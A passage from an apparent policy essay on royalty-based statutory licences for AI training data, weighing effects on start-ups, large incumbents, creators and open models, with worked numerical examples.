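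A statutory licence with a royalty on revenue would remove much of the start-up's disadvantage, because it would owe little until it had customers. But the same percentage would hurt a company with a low profit margin more. Suppose an established company and a newcomer each have sales of $100 million, but the established company spends $60 million on running its service and the newcomer spends $95 million. A 10% royalty would cut the established company's profit from $40 million to $30 million and turn the newcomer's $5 million profit into a $5 million loss. Exempting the first few million dollars of revenue would help the smallest companies, but it wouldn't prevent the newcomer's loss in this example.

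A royalty on AI sales also favours companies that earn their money elsewhere. Google can include a model in its search engine at no charge, while a start-up that sells subscriptions has to declare all of that income as AI revenue. Unless the law counts some of Google's advertising revenue, the start-up could owe more than Google for a much smaller product.

Creators also have an interest in keeping AI start-ups in the market, since rules that drive them out would leave fewer buyers for creators' work. In the model by Dai and colleagues, creators receive too little because they face one powerful buyer. Peukert recommends strong competition policy alongside a licence, because a royalty harms users more when AI companies face little competition.

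Open models need a different arrangement because their developers may have no revenue from them. Peukert proposes letting non-commercial researchers train models for free and collecting a levy if somebody later makes money from them. If a university released a model and a hosting company earned $1 million by selling access to it, a 5% levy would cost the host $50,000 and the university nothing.

This would protect academic projects, but it would also exempt a bank that downloads a free model and runs it on its own computers, because the bank sells no access to the model and there is no revenue to charge. A higher royalty on commercial models would give the bank more reason to switch to a free one, which would reduce the money reaching the people whose works trained both. A legislature could charge the bank for using the model, but it would then have to find and audit every business that runs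 one, and would lose the main practical advantage of charging a small number of AI companies.
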